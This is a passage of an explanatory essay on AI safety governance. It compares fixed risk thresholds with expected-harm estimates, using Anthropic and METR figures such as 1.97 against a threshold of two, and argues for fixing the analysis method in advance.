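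These models depend on probabilities that someone has to supply, some with almost no data behind them. If the 2% in the example were 10%, the chance of severe harm would rise from 0.44% to 1.9%, and no experiment could show which is right. A company that wanted to avoid a safeguard could choose the lower number, and outsiders would have trouble proving it wrong. Anthropic accepts that relying on arguments instead of fixed tests has this drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

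A fixed threshold is easier to check. METR could report that the August figures implied 1.97, and readers could see how close that was to two. If Anthropic had promised only to keep expected harm "low", nobody could have made such a simple comparison, and the company would have had less reason to explain itself. Two is an arbitrary number, but so is a speed limit, which still applies to drivers who calculate that going faster would be safe.

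However, Anthropic's threshold was flexible, because the company could revise the definition, choose among indicators, and decide what it expected. To make a threshold of two hard to argue away, the company would have to name the index, the baseline period and the method of analysis before the results came in. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so choosing the method in advance matters far more than whether the threshold is 1.9 or 2.1.

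The two approaches can also be used for different decisions. A fixed line, set early and with a margin, works well for triggering duties that require little judgement, such as publishing the estimate with its uncertainty and giving an outside evaluator access. The company and the evaluator can then use expected harm to decide how strong the safeguards should be. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to publish its figure of 1.97 in August, but could have continued to debate whether that figure counted as two.
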